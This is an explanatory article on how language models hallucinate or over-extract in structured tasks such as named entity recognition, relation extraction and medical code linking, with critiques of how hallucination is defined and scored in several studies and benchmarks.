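# Hallucination and keyword overfocus in language models that extract and label text

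## What are structured language tasks, and what were models said to get wrong in them?

In a structured language task, a system reads a text and must answer in a fixed form, such as a label from a closed list, a piece of the text itself, or a record with set fields. These tasks turn prose into data that a database or a statistical program can use. For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, used a separate program for each task. Large language models, which generate text of any kind, can attempt all of them on request, and after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups measured how well it did. Some early results were poor. In *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023) attributed them to several causes, including hallucination and too much attention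 to certain keywords, which they called "intrinsic pitfalls" of the models.

### Five common tasks

- Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and gives each a type. From "He lives in Chicago" a system should return "Chicago" as a location.
- Relation extraction finds how two entities stand to each other. In "In 2002, Musk founded SpaceX", the relation between the person and the organisation is "founded".
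- Event extraction finds a reported event, the word that expresses it (the trigger) and the participants (the arguments). "On Sunday, a protester stabbed an officer with a paper cutter" contains an attack, with "stabbed" as its trigger and "an officer" as its target.
- Text classification gives one label to a whole text. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, use a film review that praises "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth"; the right label is "positive".
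- Natural language inference takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is sleeping".

A span is a continuous piece of the input, such as "Chicago" or "an officer". Human annotators follow written guidelines to mark the right answers, and researchers score a system against this gold annotation. Often there is nothing to return, because a sentence names no location or reports no attack. Such an input is called a null instance. Sun and colleagues used "hallucination" mainly for errors on these inputs, such as returning a location when the sentence names none.

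### Tagging the text and writing an answer

Before ChatGPT the usual tool for these tasks was an encoder, a neural network that takes in a whole text and turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token in its context. BERT and RoBERTa are well-known encoders. Researchers fine-tune an encoder for a task by continuing its training on thousands of annotated sentences. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-NER*, describe the standard recipe for named entity recognition in two steps. The encoder computes a vector h for each token, and a small classifier then computes a probability for every permitted tag:

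p = softmax(MLP(h))

Here MLP is a small neural network that gives each tag a score, and softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. For "He lives in Chicago", the tagger outputs "outside any name" for each of the first three words and "location" for the last. Such a tagger can pick the wrong words or the wrong type, but it can't return a word that isn't in the sentence or a type that isn't on the list.

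A generative model such as GPT-3 or ChatGPT writes its answer one token at a time and can choose any token in its vocabulary at each step. For the same sentence, it might write "Chicago", "Location: Chicago", or "Chicago, Illinois", and software must then map this text back onto the input. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 to write one tag per word, it often produced the wrong number of tags, especially for long sentences. They preferred to have the model copy the sentence and put marks around the names, as did Sun and colleagues.

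Users can put solved examples, called demonstrations, in a prompt to adapt a generative model to a task without training it. One demonstration in *GPT-NER* consists of the sentence "Columbus is a city" and the same sentence with "Columbus" marked as a location. Demonstrations show the model the output format and give it some evidence about the task. A prompt with no demonstrations is called "zero-shot", and one with a few is called "few-shot".

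### Precision, recall and F1

Most scores for extraction rest on definitions like those in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which presented a benchmark of news text with four types of name: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. Precision is the percentage of the names a system returned that are correct. Recall is the percentage of the names in the gold annotation that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

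F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Over-labelling null instances, which are sentences with nothing to label, lowers precision but does not change recall. Suppose a text contains 10 names and a system returns 12 spans, 8 of them correct. Precision is 8/12, or 66.7%, recall is 8/10, or 80%, and F1 is 72.7%. If the system also wrongly marks four names in sentences that have none, precision falls to 8/16, or 50%, recall stays at 80%, and F1 falls to 61.5%.

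An answer counts as correct only if it matches the gold annotation exactly. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a system returns "defender" and a footballer's name as a single span. The system gets no credit, because the span counts as a wrong output and the name counts as missed.

### The gap in 2023

Qin and colleagues tested ChatGPT zero-shot on recognizing named entities in CoNLL 2003. It got an F1 of 53.2, against 93.0 to 94.6 for fine-tuned systems, and only 4.1 on the miscellaneous type. Sun and colleagues used a somewhat stronger setup, with randomly chosen demonstrations in the prompt, and compared ChatGPT with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large.

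| Task and dataset | ChatGPT, random demonstrations | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Names, CoNLL 2003 (F1) | 68.4 | 93.0 |
| Names, OntoNotes 5.0 (F1) | 58.3 | 89.9 |
| Event triggers, ACE 2005 (F1) | 60.3 | 74.5 |
| Event arguments, ACE 2005 (F1) | 50.2 | 63.6 |
| Film-review sentiment, SST-2 (accuracy) | 92.6 | 95.9 |

The shortfall was about 25 to 32 points for names and 3 points for sentiment, where the answer is one of two labels.

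These numbers are now dated, and they describe only prompting. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open generative models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the best of them, LLaMA3.1-8B, scored 93.85 on CoNLL 2003, against 93.64 for the best encoder-based system in their comparison. The same eight models scored far lower with five demonstrations and no fine-tuning. A generative model can thus do the task about as well as a tagger once it has been trained on the annotated data.

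### The diagnosis

Sun and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's weak results to three causes in their abstract and add a fourth in their introduction. One is prompt length. ChatGPT then accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so a user could show it only a small fraction of the annotated examples on which an encoder trains. CoNLL 2003, for example, has about 14,000 training sentences, but Wang and colleagues used 32 demonstrations in one of their GPT-3 comparisons, under the same limit. Another cause is the mismatch between generating text and tagging it. In the introduction, Sun and colleagues add that standard prompts leave much of ChatGPT's reasoning ability unused. The last cause is the model's intrinsic pitfalls. In the abstract they give hallucination and keyword overfocus as examples, followed by "etc."; in the introduction they mention only hallucination, which they describe as a tendency to "overconfidently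 label null instances".

The team then built a remedy for each cause and added the remedies one after another, on 21 datasets. For names in CoNLL 2003, the largest gains came from the demonstrations. When a fine-tuned RoBERTa picked training examples similar to the input, F1 rose from 68.4 to 84.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the encoder's score. Voting over several prompts, each with different demonstrations, raised it to 88.2. The model was the same throughout, so most of the initial gap came from what the prompt contained. However, the RoBERTa that chose the examples had been trained on the full dataset, so some of the encoder's advantage reached ChatGPT through them. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap that remained after all remedies to the mismatch between the task and text generation, without mentioning the pitfalls there.

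### How much evidence stood behind the two pitfalls

The paper works through one example of hallucination. ChatGPT marks "Hunan" as a location in the phrase "Hunan Office in Beijing", and Sun and colleagues treat this as an error that a second prompt, in which the model checks its own answer, should remove. But Hunan is a Chinese province and the word appears in the text, so the model has not made anything up. Whether the answer is wrong depends on the annotation rules. Marking "Hunan" alone would presumably be a mistake under flat annotation, where names may not overlap and "Hunan Office" would be one organisation, but it could well be right under nested annotation, where one name may sit inside another. Wang and colleagues, seven of whose eight authors also co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, give "The Chinese embassy in France" as an example of nested annotation, with "Chinese" labelled as a geographical-political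 entity inside the name of a facility. The Hunan example also doesn't fit the team's own definition of hallucination, which is extracting entities from sentences that contain none, because the phrase contains Beijing.

*GPT-NER* gives a better example. GPT-3 was asked to mark locations in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17" and marked "Hendrix". No plausible guideline would count the guitarist as a location, and the sentence contains no locations.

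Disputes like the one over Hunan also appear in the benchmark data. Zhan and colleagues report that their fine-tuned LLaMA labelled "Permian" as a location in a sentence about "Permian cash prices". The gold label is "miscellaneous", because the CoNLL guidelines put adjectives derived from place names in that category. Qin and colleagues show that GPT-3.5 marked "AMERICAN FOOTBALL CONFERENCE" as an entity where the gold annotation had none, although the conference is an organisation. They suspect that the very low score on the miscellaneous type partly reflects a different understanding of what the type covers.

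GPT-3 over-labels names in some settings, but this tendency varies with the dataset and the prompt. Where over-labelling is the main problem, precision should be lower than recall. Sun and colleagues report only F1, but Wang and colleagues give both scores for GPT-3. On CoNLL 2003 with random demonstrations, precision was 77.04 and recall 68.69. For every 1,000 names in the gold annotation, that is roughly 205 wrong outputs and 313 misses, so GPT-3's larger problem in this setting was leaving names out. The wrong outputs include names with a wrong boundary or type as well as labels on null instances. When the demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the input sentence, precision was the lower score, at 81.04 against 88.00 for recall. On OntoNotes 5.0, precision was lower even with random demonstrations.

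The evidence for keyword overfocus is even weaker. Sun and colleagues describe a text that opens "The news agency reports that the government ..." and a question about its topic. ChatGPT answers "news", which they attribute to the phrase "The news agency". The quoted text breaks off before any topic appears, and the example includes no list of permitted topics or gold answer, so a reader cannot tell which label was right. They also don't replace the phrase and check whether the answer changes, which would directly test whether it decided the label. Their explanation also fits poorly with the word "intrinsic", because they write that surface words dominate due to "the limited demonstrations in prompts", which is a consequence of the token limit.

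The paper, including its appendix, does not report how often either failure occurs. Its tables give one overall score per dataset and setting. The only evidence is indirect. Scores rose a little in most cases when the team added self-checking, and on some sentence-level tasks when it had ChatGPT label several paraphrases of the input and vote. These gains do not show which errors were corrected.

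Sun and colleagues also stretch the term "hallucination". They write that it severely limits ChatGPT on commonsense questions, a multiple-choice task in which one option is always right, so there are no null instances. There the word seems to mean little more than "wrong answer". The paper has other signs of haste. One worked inference example gives "no" as the ideal answer although the premise plainly entails the hypothesis, and the table meant for relation-extraction scores repeats the event-extraction scores. The two pitfalls may still be real, but these problems mean that the 2023 paper is a source for the hypothesis and hardly a test of it.

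### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Sun and colleagues call the pitfalls intrinsic, meaning that they come from the model rather than from the prompt limit or the form of the task. The survey *Decoding ChatGPT* (2023) similarly lists hallucination among the limitations "inherent to ChatGPT". It adds that the developers can overcome these limitations, chiefly with better algorithms or training data, so an intrinsic failure in this sense need not be permanent.

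Research on summarisation has an older, unrelated usage that divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Sun and colleagues cite for the term "hallucination", defines the two types slightly differently. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is something the source can neither support nor refute. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, the hallucination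 is extrinsic, even if the statement is true.

The summarisation terms describe how an output relates to its source, so a reader can apply them to a single answer. GPT-3's "Hendrix" is intrinsic in that sense because it misdescribes a word in the sentence. Testing whether the error is intrinsic to GPT-3, meaning that the model itself causes it, requires changing the prompt, the output form or the annotation rules and seeing whether the error stays.

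## What counts as a hallucination when the answer is a label or a piece of text?

Researchers who report hallucination rates for extraction and labelling do not all count the same errors. Some count every label that the gold annotation lacks, and others count only names or codes that do not exist. One sentence is enough to show the differences:

"Tom Hanks joined the Riverside Choir on Monday."

Suppose a system must mark the people, organisations and locations in this sentence, give each organisation's number in a public register, and choose the person's occupation from a list that includes "cannot determine". The right answer marks one person ("Tom Hanks"), one organisation ("Riverside Choir") and no location, and gives the choir's register number. For the occupation, the right choice is "cannot determine", because people of any profession can join a choir.

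### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| String absent from the text | "Hillside Choir" as an organisation | Search the text for the string |
| Real string, but not an item of the kind asked for | "Monday" as an organisation | Compare with the gold annotation, or ask a human reader |
| Label on a null instance | "California" as a location | Check whether the gold annotation has any location |
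| Label outside the permitted list | "Monday" as a date | Compare the label with the list |
| Identifier that does not exist | A register number that no organisation has | Look the number up |
| True of the world, but unsupported by the text | "Actor" as the occupation | Look for evidence in the text alone |

One output can belong to two rows. For example, "California" is a label on a null instance, because the sentence names no location, and it is also a string that doesn't appear in the text.

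A string or code that appears neither in the text nor in the permitted list is invented, and a program can usually detect it by searching both. Over-extraction means returning text that is in the input but is not the kind of item requested, as when GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a location. A search can't detect this error, so only a gold annotation or a human reader can reveal it. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "unmentioned spans", which do not exist in the input, from "unannotated spans", which are not marked in the test set. An unannotated span may be correct, since annotators also miss things. The study found so many of them in some tasks that it questions the quality of the annotation.

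A label outside the permitted list can still describe the text correctly, as when a system labels Monday a date although dates were not requested. *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (2023) therefore counts types outside the label set separately from wrong types. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, discuss a sentence in which net cash "was largely driven by investing activities". The triplet (Net cash, driven_by, investing activities) restates it accurately, but they count the relation as a hallucination because "driven_by" is not on their list. A system can also break a schema while using only permitted labels. ChatGPT once returned (Leningrad, located in, Kirov Ballet), which *RexUIE* (2023) rejects because the Kirov Ballet is an organisation and the last slot requires a location.

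Identifiers look like the easiest case, because a code either exists or does not. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked models to link phrases in hospital records to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that gives every clinical concept a number. The last digit of each number is a checksum calculated from the other digits, so a program can reject most invented codes without looking them up. About one random number in ten would still pass, so a full check also looks up the code.

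Even so, whether a code exists depends on the register and the edition. SNOMED CT had retired some of the models' codes, and others came from extensions that organisations such as the UK's National Health Service maintain. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary, and one of these was correct for the blood measurement in question. Born and colleagues list retired codes among their types of hallucination, but their headline rate can't include all of them, because when GPT-5.2 worked from the raw text, 18.7% of its distinct codes were malformed and 4.6% were retired, which together exceed the headline rate of 19.5%.

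### Null instances

*GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the null case in relation extraction. Given a text, two entities in it and a set of permitted relations, the system must output one of those relations, or NULL if none of them holds. NULL can therefore be the right answer even when the entities are related. If the set contains "founded" and "employs" but nothing for rivalry, the right answer for two rival firms is NULL. A model that detects the rivalry but outputs the nearest permitted label makes an error, even though the firms are related.

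Wan and colleagues call a model's tendency to give null instances a permitted label "overpredicting", and Wang and colleagues call it both "hallucination" and "overprediction". *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, reports that GPT-3 rarely answered "none" on a dataset of drug interactions, which gave it high recall and low precision.

How much this habit lowers precision depends on the share of null instances in a dataset. In the four datasets that Wan and colleagues use, that share is 17.4% (SemEval), 79.4% (TACRED), 90.2% (SciERC) and 95.6% (ACE05). A model that labels every real relation correctly but also gives a relation to one null pair in five would make about 35 such errors per 1,000 pairs on SemEval, where 826 pairs have a relation, and its precision would be 96%. On ACE05, the same model would make about 191 errors against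 44 real relations, and its precision would be 19%.

The way a user splits the question also creates null instances. *GPT-NER* asks GPT-3 about one entity type at a time. OntoNotes 5.0 has 18 types, so a sentence that contains only a person and a date produces 16 null instances. If a single prompt covered all 18 types, the same sentence would not be a null instance.

An answer can also count as a hallucination when the information it needs is missing. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinated passages, counts it as a hallucination when a response treats an unspecified restaurant amenity as absent. For example, a listing that does not mention parking gives no reason to write "no parking". *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* counts it as a hallucination when a model assigns a category to a species whose name the researchers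 made up, since the prompt allows the answer "NA".

### Labels that are true but unsupported

The label "actor" is true of the famous Tom Hanks, but it is still a wrong answer if the text doesn't support it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) separate whether the text supports a label from whether the label is true of the named person, two questions that most evaluations merge. Their table shows the possible combinations. The examples below vary what the sentence reveals about Tom Hanks.

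| | Label fits the famous Tom Hanks | Label does not fit him |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports the label | Valid and true: the text calls him an actor, and the label is "actor" | Valid, though the text is mistaken or concerns a namesake: the text calls him a plumber, and the label is "plumber" |
| The text does not support the label | Invalid but true: the text gives no occupation, and the label is "actor" | Invalid and false: the text gives no occupation, and the label is "politician" |

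When the task is to record what a text expresses, a label is valid if the text supports it, even if the label is false in the real world. Checking labels against outside facts tests only whether they are true. If a researcher uses an encyclopedia that lists a person as an actor, the label "actor" passes whether or not the text supports it. The same check rejects "plumber", even when the text gives that occupation and "plumber" is the right answer. More thorough fact-checking would not catch an unsupported "actor" label, because the label is true.

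Human checkers can miss the error too. Wang and Song point out that people who recognise the name may make the same assumption as the model, and that a random sample will rarely include short, uninformative texts about famous people. A better test is to keep the sentence and replace the name with an unknown one. If the label changes from "actor" to "cannot determine", the original label came from the name. Wang and Song used this method in their experiment, on texts whose valid labels they had fixed in advance.

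The error is also uneven, because it affects only people the model recognises. A study that used these labels to measure how often news items mention a person's job would get an inflated figure for celebrities and an accurate one for everyone else.

General definitions of hallucination disagree on this case. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an extrinsic hallucination can contain accurate information from outside the source, so "actor" would qualify. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. That would exclude "actor", because a knowledge base can easily verify that Tom Hanks is one. They then propose a different division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world or cannot be verified, and faithfulness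 hallucinations, which depart from the user's input or are internally inconsistent. "Actor" doesn't contradict anything in the sentence, so it is a faithfulness hallucination mainly because the model ignored an instruction to use only the text.

### String matching and matching by meaning

The easiest test for invented content is to search the source for the exact output, but this can greatly overstate the problem. For example, *RexUIE* lists ChatGPT's answer "Coats Michael" under words that did not exist in the original, although the text had "Michael Coats" and ChatGPT had only reversed the order of the name.

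To measure the size of the effect, Wesslund and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract triplets from Volvo's 2024 annual report, five sentences at a time, and checked every subject and object in two ways. The strict check flagged any string that did not appear word for word in its five-sentence chunk. The hybrid check used a second language model to judge whether the chunk mentioned each flagged entity in other words.

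| Share flagged as hallucinated | Exact string matching | Exact matching, then a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 65.2% | 1.6% |
| Objects | 22.5% | 0.24% |

Most of the flagged subjects were correct. The model often replaced a pronoun or an implied subject with the name of the company or thing it referred to, which makes a triplet more useful in a database but causes the string match to fail. Objects are more often amounts, dates and names of financial instruments, which a model can copy word for word.

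The low figures are less certain than they look, because Wesslund and colleagues checked only 10 of the judge's decisions by hand. All 10 were right, but the judge cleared about 64% of all subjects. If it was wrong about one in ten of those, the true rate for subjects would be about 8% rather than 1.6%. Whether a subject counts as hallucinated also depends on the size of the chunk. One of their examples is "The Group", which the model inferred and which does not appear in the chunk, but a person reading the whole report might well accept it.

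Looser string matching does not solve the problem, because a small difference in spelling can change the meaning. In another of their examples, the source gives net cash as SEK 27.1 billion and the output has "SEK 27.2 bn". *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models fill in records from PDF documents, uses a similarity threshold of 0.8 for fuzzy text matching. "SEK 27.2 bn" differs from "SEK 27.1 bn" in one character out of 11, a similarity of about 0.91, so this rule would accept the wrong amount. It would also reject "Coats Michael". *ExtractBench* avoids such results by letting the schema set a separate rule for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, a language model compares free text by meaning, and amounts may differ by a small margin such as 0.1%. The wrong amount is off by about 0.4%, so it would fail.

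The denominator can change the hallucination rate as much as the matching rule can. When Born and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct spans and asked only for the codes, 19.3% of all the codes it returned did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raises the share to 52.5%, because the model repeated real codes far more often than invented ones.

### A value in an empty field

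When a record has fixed fields, the document often leaves some of them unanswered, so a benchmark also needs a rule for scoring those fields. Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called ExtractBench, use different rules.

In work published in February, Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a field that holds a value, one that holds an explicit null, and one that is missing from the output. They call an error an omission if the gold record has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination if the gold record has null and the output has a value. They separate the two because a hallucination puts false information into a database, while an omission loses true information. Their published results give overall pass rates but don't break failures down into these types.

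Their rule also counts some values that appear in the source, even though they describe a hallucination as a value absent from it. For example, if a model fills an empty "end date" field with the start date from the line above, the rule counts that as a hallucination because the gold field is null.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, the July benchmark, treat a missing field and an explicit null as the same answer. Every single-value field counts towards both precision and recall, and a correct null earns credit. A value in an empty field therefore lowers both scores, and so does a null where the document has a value. Consider a form with ten fields, six filled in and four blank:

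| System | Score in the July ExtractBench | Conventional F1, counting only filled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gets all six values right, but also fills the four blanks | 60% | 75% |
| Leaves the four blanks empty, but misses four of the six values | 60% | 50% |

Under conventional scoring, the first system has perfect recall and 60% precision, and the second has perfect precision and 33% recall. The July benchmark gives both systems the same precision, recall and F1, so readers can't tell from its totals whether a system tends to invent values or miss them. Its precision and recall can differ only for lists of records, where an extra record lowers precision and a missing one lowers recall.

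Zhang and colleagues call a value invented for a blank field "over-extraction", a term that elsewhere refers to real but unwanted pieces of text. When a checkbox on a scanned form is blank, they accept either "false" or null for some fields, since both readings are reasonable.

### The broad and the narrow definition

The 2023 papers used the word much more broadly. Sun and colleagues write that hallucination produces "false positive predictions with high confidence". A written answer such as "Hendrix" comes without a confidence score, so in practice this definition covers almost any false positive. Born and colleagues take the narrow view. They call a code a hallucination only if it doesn't exist, and they call a real code for the wrong concept an "alignment error".

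In 2026, "hallucination" was used both for labels that don't exist and for real labels that don't fit the text. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign German procedure codes to 100 reports of brain-tumour operations, under five conditions. They counted a nonexistent code as a "nonsense" hallucination and a real code that did not fit the report as a "misuse" hallucination. On average, they found 34.4 hallucinations per 100 reports. Counting only nonexistent codes would reduce that average to 18.8.

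The argument for the broad definition is that a wrong code can do harm even if the code exists. A real code for an operation that never took place puts an error in a patient's bill or record, and as Lehmann and colleagues note, it is harder to notice than a nonexistent code, which any lookup exposes. A low hallucination rate under the narrow definition can also mislead. When GPT-5.2 had to choose each SNOMED CT code from five retrieved candidates, all of its codes existed, but its precision was only 16%. Without the candidates, in an otherwise similar setup, 14% of its codes did not exist, but its precision was 72%.

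A program can apply the narrow definition without a gold annotation. A broad count is affected by every gap and dispute in the annotation, such as the one over "Hunan". The narrow definition also identifies an error specific to generative models, since a tagger cannot invent a name. If "hallucination" covers all false positives, taggers hallucinate too, and hallucination no longer explains why ChatGPT did worse than they did.

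A definition based only on whether the text supports the output falls between the two. It excludes "Coats Michael" and "driven_by", which the text supports despite their form, and includes "Monday" as an organisation and "actor" as an occupation. This definition is closest to the older meaning of "hallucination" in summarisation research. Its drawback is that deciding whether a text supports a label takes a careful reader, or a second model whose own judgements need checking.

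## Do models mostly invent content, or choose the wrong text?

Researchers who classify extraction errors usually find that only a small minority are made-up text. Most of the extra text that models return appears in the document but either does not answer the question or answers it in a way the annotators did not record. Models often invent text mainly when they are small or when the answer is an identifier that the document does not contain.

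### ChatGPT's errors on names

In *Is Information Extraction Solved by ChatGPT?*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT on the CoNLL 2003 test sentences without demonstrations and sorted its 19,348 errors on names into seven groups.

| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the sentence that the annotators had not marked | 6,361 | 32.9% |
| Right span, wrong type | 4,296 | 22.2% |
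| Name missed | 2,979 | 15.4% |
| Other, such as a wrong output format | 2,801 | 14.4% |
| Wrong position or boundaries | 1,744 | 9.0% |
| Right span, type outside the permitted list | 883 | 4.6% |
| String absent from the sentence | 284 | 1.5% |

Only about one error in 68 was a string that was not in the sentence. Errors that used real but unmarked text from the sentence were about 22 times as common.

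Some of the other errors are hardly mistakes, because ChatGPT tended to return slightly longer spans than the annotators had marked, such as "The University of Michigan" for "University of Michigan". Han and colleagues therefore tried a softer rule, which accepts an answer if one span contains the other and their spelling is similar enough. This raised F1 from 60.1 to 62.1 on CoNLL 2003 and from 23.4 to 34.0 on the nested names of ACE 2005. But the rule also accepts "Western Australia" for "Australia", a pair from their own examples, although the two are different places.

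Han and colleagues also tested how much the surrounding text matters by inserting irrelevant passages before and after each input. The passages contained nothing to extract, but F1 for names fell from 60.1 to 46.1, and scores fell on all 14 tasks tested. The smallest drop, from 39.3 to 37.9, was in relation classification, where the prompt already includes the two entities. They report only F1 for this test, so the loss could come from extra answers taken from the added passages, missed items, or both.

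ChatGPT also made errors that involved no surplus text. Han and colleagues swapped the two entities in one-way relations, such as a person being born in a city, so that the right answer became "no relation". ChatGPT failed to change its answer to "no relation" in 72 to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Background mentions in long reports

Inserted passages are artificial, but long documents naturally contain a lot of irrelevant text. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) studied 315 reports on hacking campaigns, from which a model had to extract the group behind the attack, the software vulnerabilities involved, and the attack techniques. The reports normally give each vulnerability's number in CVE, a public catalogue. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, processed all the reports, and Qian added the larger GPT-6.1-Sol as a control. Qian fixed the prompts,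 scoring and pass marks before the evaluation.

The models found most of what the gold annotation contains, with recall between 0.81 and 0.99, but their precision was only 0.03 to 0.34. The larger model did no better on vulnerabilities, with precision of 0.057 and recall of 0.899. The low-cost models' self-reported confidence averaged 80 or more out of 100.

In the 93 test reports, GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1 vulnerability strings per report, while the gold annotation has at most two. Its precision was 0.069, so on average about one string per report was correct (15.1 × 0.069 ≈ 1.04) and 14 were false positives. Its recall was 0.884, which implies an average of about 1.2 gold vulnerabilities per report (1.04 / 0.884). Even if the model had found all of them, its precision would have been only about 8% if it still returned 15 strings per report.

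A simple text search could get similar scores. If a report mentions 15 vulnerabilities and the attackers used one of them, a search that copies everything starting with "CVE-" would have perfect recall and 6.7% precision. The gold annotation marks only the primary items of each campaign, so a model that lists every vulnerability in the report will have low precision even if it copies each number correctly. Qian's scoring also counts every returned mention as a prediction, so the 15 strings may include repeats.

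The models made up almost none of the false vulnerability names. A search found 99.7 to 99.8% of them in the report, depending on the model. To find out what was wrong with the surplus items, Qian sampled 360 candidates from the output of the two low-cost models, covering all three kinds of item. The annotators judged whether each string occurs in the report, whether it belongs to the incident, and whether the model had attached it to the incident correctly.

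| What the candidate was | Rows in the sample | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention, not part of this incident | 134 | 65.6% |
| Part of the incident, but missing from the gold annotation | 120 | 19.9% |
| Correct, and in the gold annotation | 52 | 10.0% |
| In the gold annotation, but not part of the incident according to the annotators | 11 | 2.7% |
| No support in the report | 37 | 1.2% |
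| Unresolved, or attached wrongly | 6 | 0.6% |

The two columns differ because unsupported candidates were rare and Qian put all of them into the sample. They make up 10.3% of the sample's rows, but 1.2% after weighting by how often each kind of candidate occurs in the full output. With background mentions, Qian writes, "'mentioned' is mistaken for 'used'". For example, a report might mention, for comparison, a vulnerability that the same group exploited years earlier.

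Qian presents the weighted figures as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if the 10.0% of correct answers is included. Without the correct answers, the ranking is the same, with background mentions making up about 73% of the remainder, gaps in the gold annotation 22%, and unsupported candidates 1.3%.

The larger uncertainty is that language models annotated the sample. Two models from other vendors labelled it, and a third settled 36 disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), was 0.79 without the borderline cases and 0.68 with them. Qian plans a human check of part of the sample. This would be useful because, in the table, the annotating models judged 11 of the 63 candidates that match the gold annotation to be irrelevant to the incident. Either the gold annotation or the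 annotating models were wrong in each of those cases. Such errors could move many items between "background mention" and "missing from the gold annotation".

This problem has less effect on the low share of unsupported items, because that share depends mainly on whether a string occurs in the report. However, Qian's search was deliberately lenient, so the share is a lower bound. A stricter search would count some supported answers as unsupported, because models often return the standard name of an attack technique where the report describes it in other words. For example, a model may return "Spearphishing Link" where the report has "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment".

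How much of the over-listing is the models' fault depends on what they were asked to list. An earlier audit of the same collection found a precision of 0.67 to 0.72 for vulnerabilities, roughly ten times Qian's figures, and Qian attributes the difference to its matching rule, which considered only primary items. When Qian asked the models for primary items, to match the gold annotation, scores for attacker groups rose by 0.11 and 0.17, but the models still over-listed vulnerabilities. The definition of what counts as an item is therefore not the whole problem, and the models apparently could not tell from the report which vulnerabilities mattered.

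In a newer set of 30 reports from 2022 to 2025, background mentions were again the largest group, at 51.2%. The annotating models agreed much less on this set, with a kappa of 0.53.

### Codes that a model must supply itself

Models invent content far more often when they must give a code for a phrase in the document. Born and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all since superseded, on linking phrases in hospital discharge summaries to SNOMED CT codes. The test set has 68 summaries and 24,087 annotated links. The researchers ran each model in four set-ups and counted a code as nonexistent if it was missing from the US release of SNOMED CT current at the time.

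| Set-up | Nonexistent, share of all codes | Nonexistent, share of distinct codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds phrases and gives their character positions | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% | 1.8–16.3% |
| Model finds phrases and gives their wording | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% | 44.1–61.2% |
| Model receives the correct phrases | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% | (accuracy 29.8–45.3%) |
| Model finds phrases, then picks from five retrieved codes | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 18.7–22.6% |

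We can't infer much about medical knowledge from the very low F1 in the first row, because language models are bad at counting characters and an answer with the wrong position gets no credit.

#### Why the two rates differ

Invented codes make up a larger share of distinct codes than of total output because models reuse real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model returns 100 codes. Ninety come from 30 real codes used three times each, and ten are invented codes used once each. The invented codes are 10% of the output but 25% of the distinct codes (10 of 40).

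When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the correct phrases, 19.3% of all the codes it produced and 52.5% of the distinct codes did not exist, so the average real code must have appeared about 4.6 times as often as the average nonexistent one. Born and colleagues found that a few invented codes recur often, while many others occur once or a few times. A hospital that wants to know how many entries in its records are wrong needs the rate for all codes. The rate for distinct codes matters to someone compiling a list of the conditions in an archive, since up to half of that list could be spurious.

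#### Which phrases led to invented codes

The phrases that most often received nonexistent codes were mostly short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, RDW and AnGap. Born and colleagues checked whether the models invented codes because no valid one existed. They looked for the top 100 of these phrases from each set-up in the gold annotation. When the models chose the phrases themselves, 50 to 81 of the 100 had a code there, so a correct code existed for at least half.

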